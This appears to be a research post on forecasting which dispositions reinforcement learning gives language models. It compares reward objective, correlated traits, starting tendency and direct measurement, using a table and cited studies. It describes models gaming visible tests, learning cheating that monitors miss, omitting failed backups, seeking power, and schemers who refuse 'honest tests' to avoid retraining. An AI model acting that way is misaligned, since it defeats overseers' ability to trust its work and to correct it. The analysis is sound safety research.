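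A developer can compare the average rewards of two variants to find out whether the objective distinguishes them. The developer can detect coupling by changing the reward for a common behavior and measuring the rare one, or by using checkpoints to average the covariance in Price's equation over many updates. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* counts an untargeted trait as a hitchhiker if that average differs from zero. Agreement between replicate runs rules out chance, but the runs may still share a tendency that came from their starting model and that no reward affected.

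Together, the answers suggest a method of prediction. The objective is the best guide if training included many informative examples, the objective distinguished the variants, and the new situation resembles training in the ways that matter. If the objective did not act directly on the behavior, but the behavior is coupled to others that were selected, the correlated traits are a better guide. If neither applies, the starting tendency should predict well when replicate runs agree. If the runs disagree, or if a wrong prediction would have serious consequences, researchers have to measure the finished model directly. The table applies this method to three contrasting dispositions and to the failed backups.

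| Disposition | Informative examples | Distinguished by the objective | Coupled to selected behavior | Agreement between runs | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing visible tests | Very many | Strongly | Yes | Likely | The objective |
| Tone of private reasoning | Very many | Barely | Somewhat | Likely in general style, less so in detail | Starting tendency |
| Reporting failed backups | None | No | Probably, to thoroughness | Unknown | Correlated traits |
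| Response to a never-seen chance to gain power | None | No | Unknown | Unknown | Direct measurement |

Passing visible tests is the easiest behavior to predict. The objective implies that a coding model will try to pass the tests it can see, which is different from writing correct code. Redwood Research reports that current models routinely write code that only produces the answers needed to pass the tests. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers built four games with different loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

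A forecaster has to consider the objective as the developers applied it, including their monitors' mistakes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confined the updates from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, so the two kinds were probably coupled. The objective is a less certain guide to how a model will cheat, since the model may never have tried the method that earns the most reward.

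Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily shape a trait just because the trait appears often in training. Every attempt's private reasoning has some tone, such as brisk, anxious or cheerful, but a grader that reads only the final answer gives the same reward for any tone that leads to equally good answers. The best prediction is that the model will reason in much the same tone as it did before reinforcement learning, with some change where a tone is correlated with better answers.

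A developer could check whether a tone is neutral by comparing the rewards of anxious and calm attempts, as Beam's developers did for other behaviors. With 30 groups of 16 attempts, half anxious and half calm, the difference in average reward would have a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations. By Beam's equation, an advantage of that size would take about 11 times as long to produce the same change in tone as an advantage of one standard deviation. A long training run could therefore still amplify a difference too small for this check to detect.

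For the failed backups, a forecaster should look at how thorough the model is on related tasks, especially when the extra work isn't rewarded. The model's starting tendencies are a useful second source of evidence, and here they support the same prediction.

The model's behavior is hardest to predict when it has a chance to gain power. Training contained nothing like this situation, and the candidate motives lead to different predictions about it. Correlated traits offer some guidance, because training on beneficial conversations can improve behavior elsewhere and learning to cheat can worsen it. But having the password to the servers differs from ordinary coding tasks in how much the model could gain by misbehaving, and that difference is the one that matters for this prediction.

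Measuring these dispositions directly is also difficult. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own weights and training inside an isolated system and see what it does. A model that wants reward on the current task should accept and give itself the maximum reward. An influence-seeker should refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain or replace it, and most schemers would have the same reason to refuse. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of good motives than an acceptance is of bad ones. The model may also disbelieve the offer, and training it on the results may just teach it to distrust such offers.

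A tester can reduce these problems by keeping the tests out of training and placing the opportunity inside realistic work, for example by having a password turn up during a bug fix. The result still describes the model only at the time of the test, so the tester would have to repeat the measurement if the model keeps a long-term memory or continues to learn while in use.
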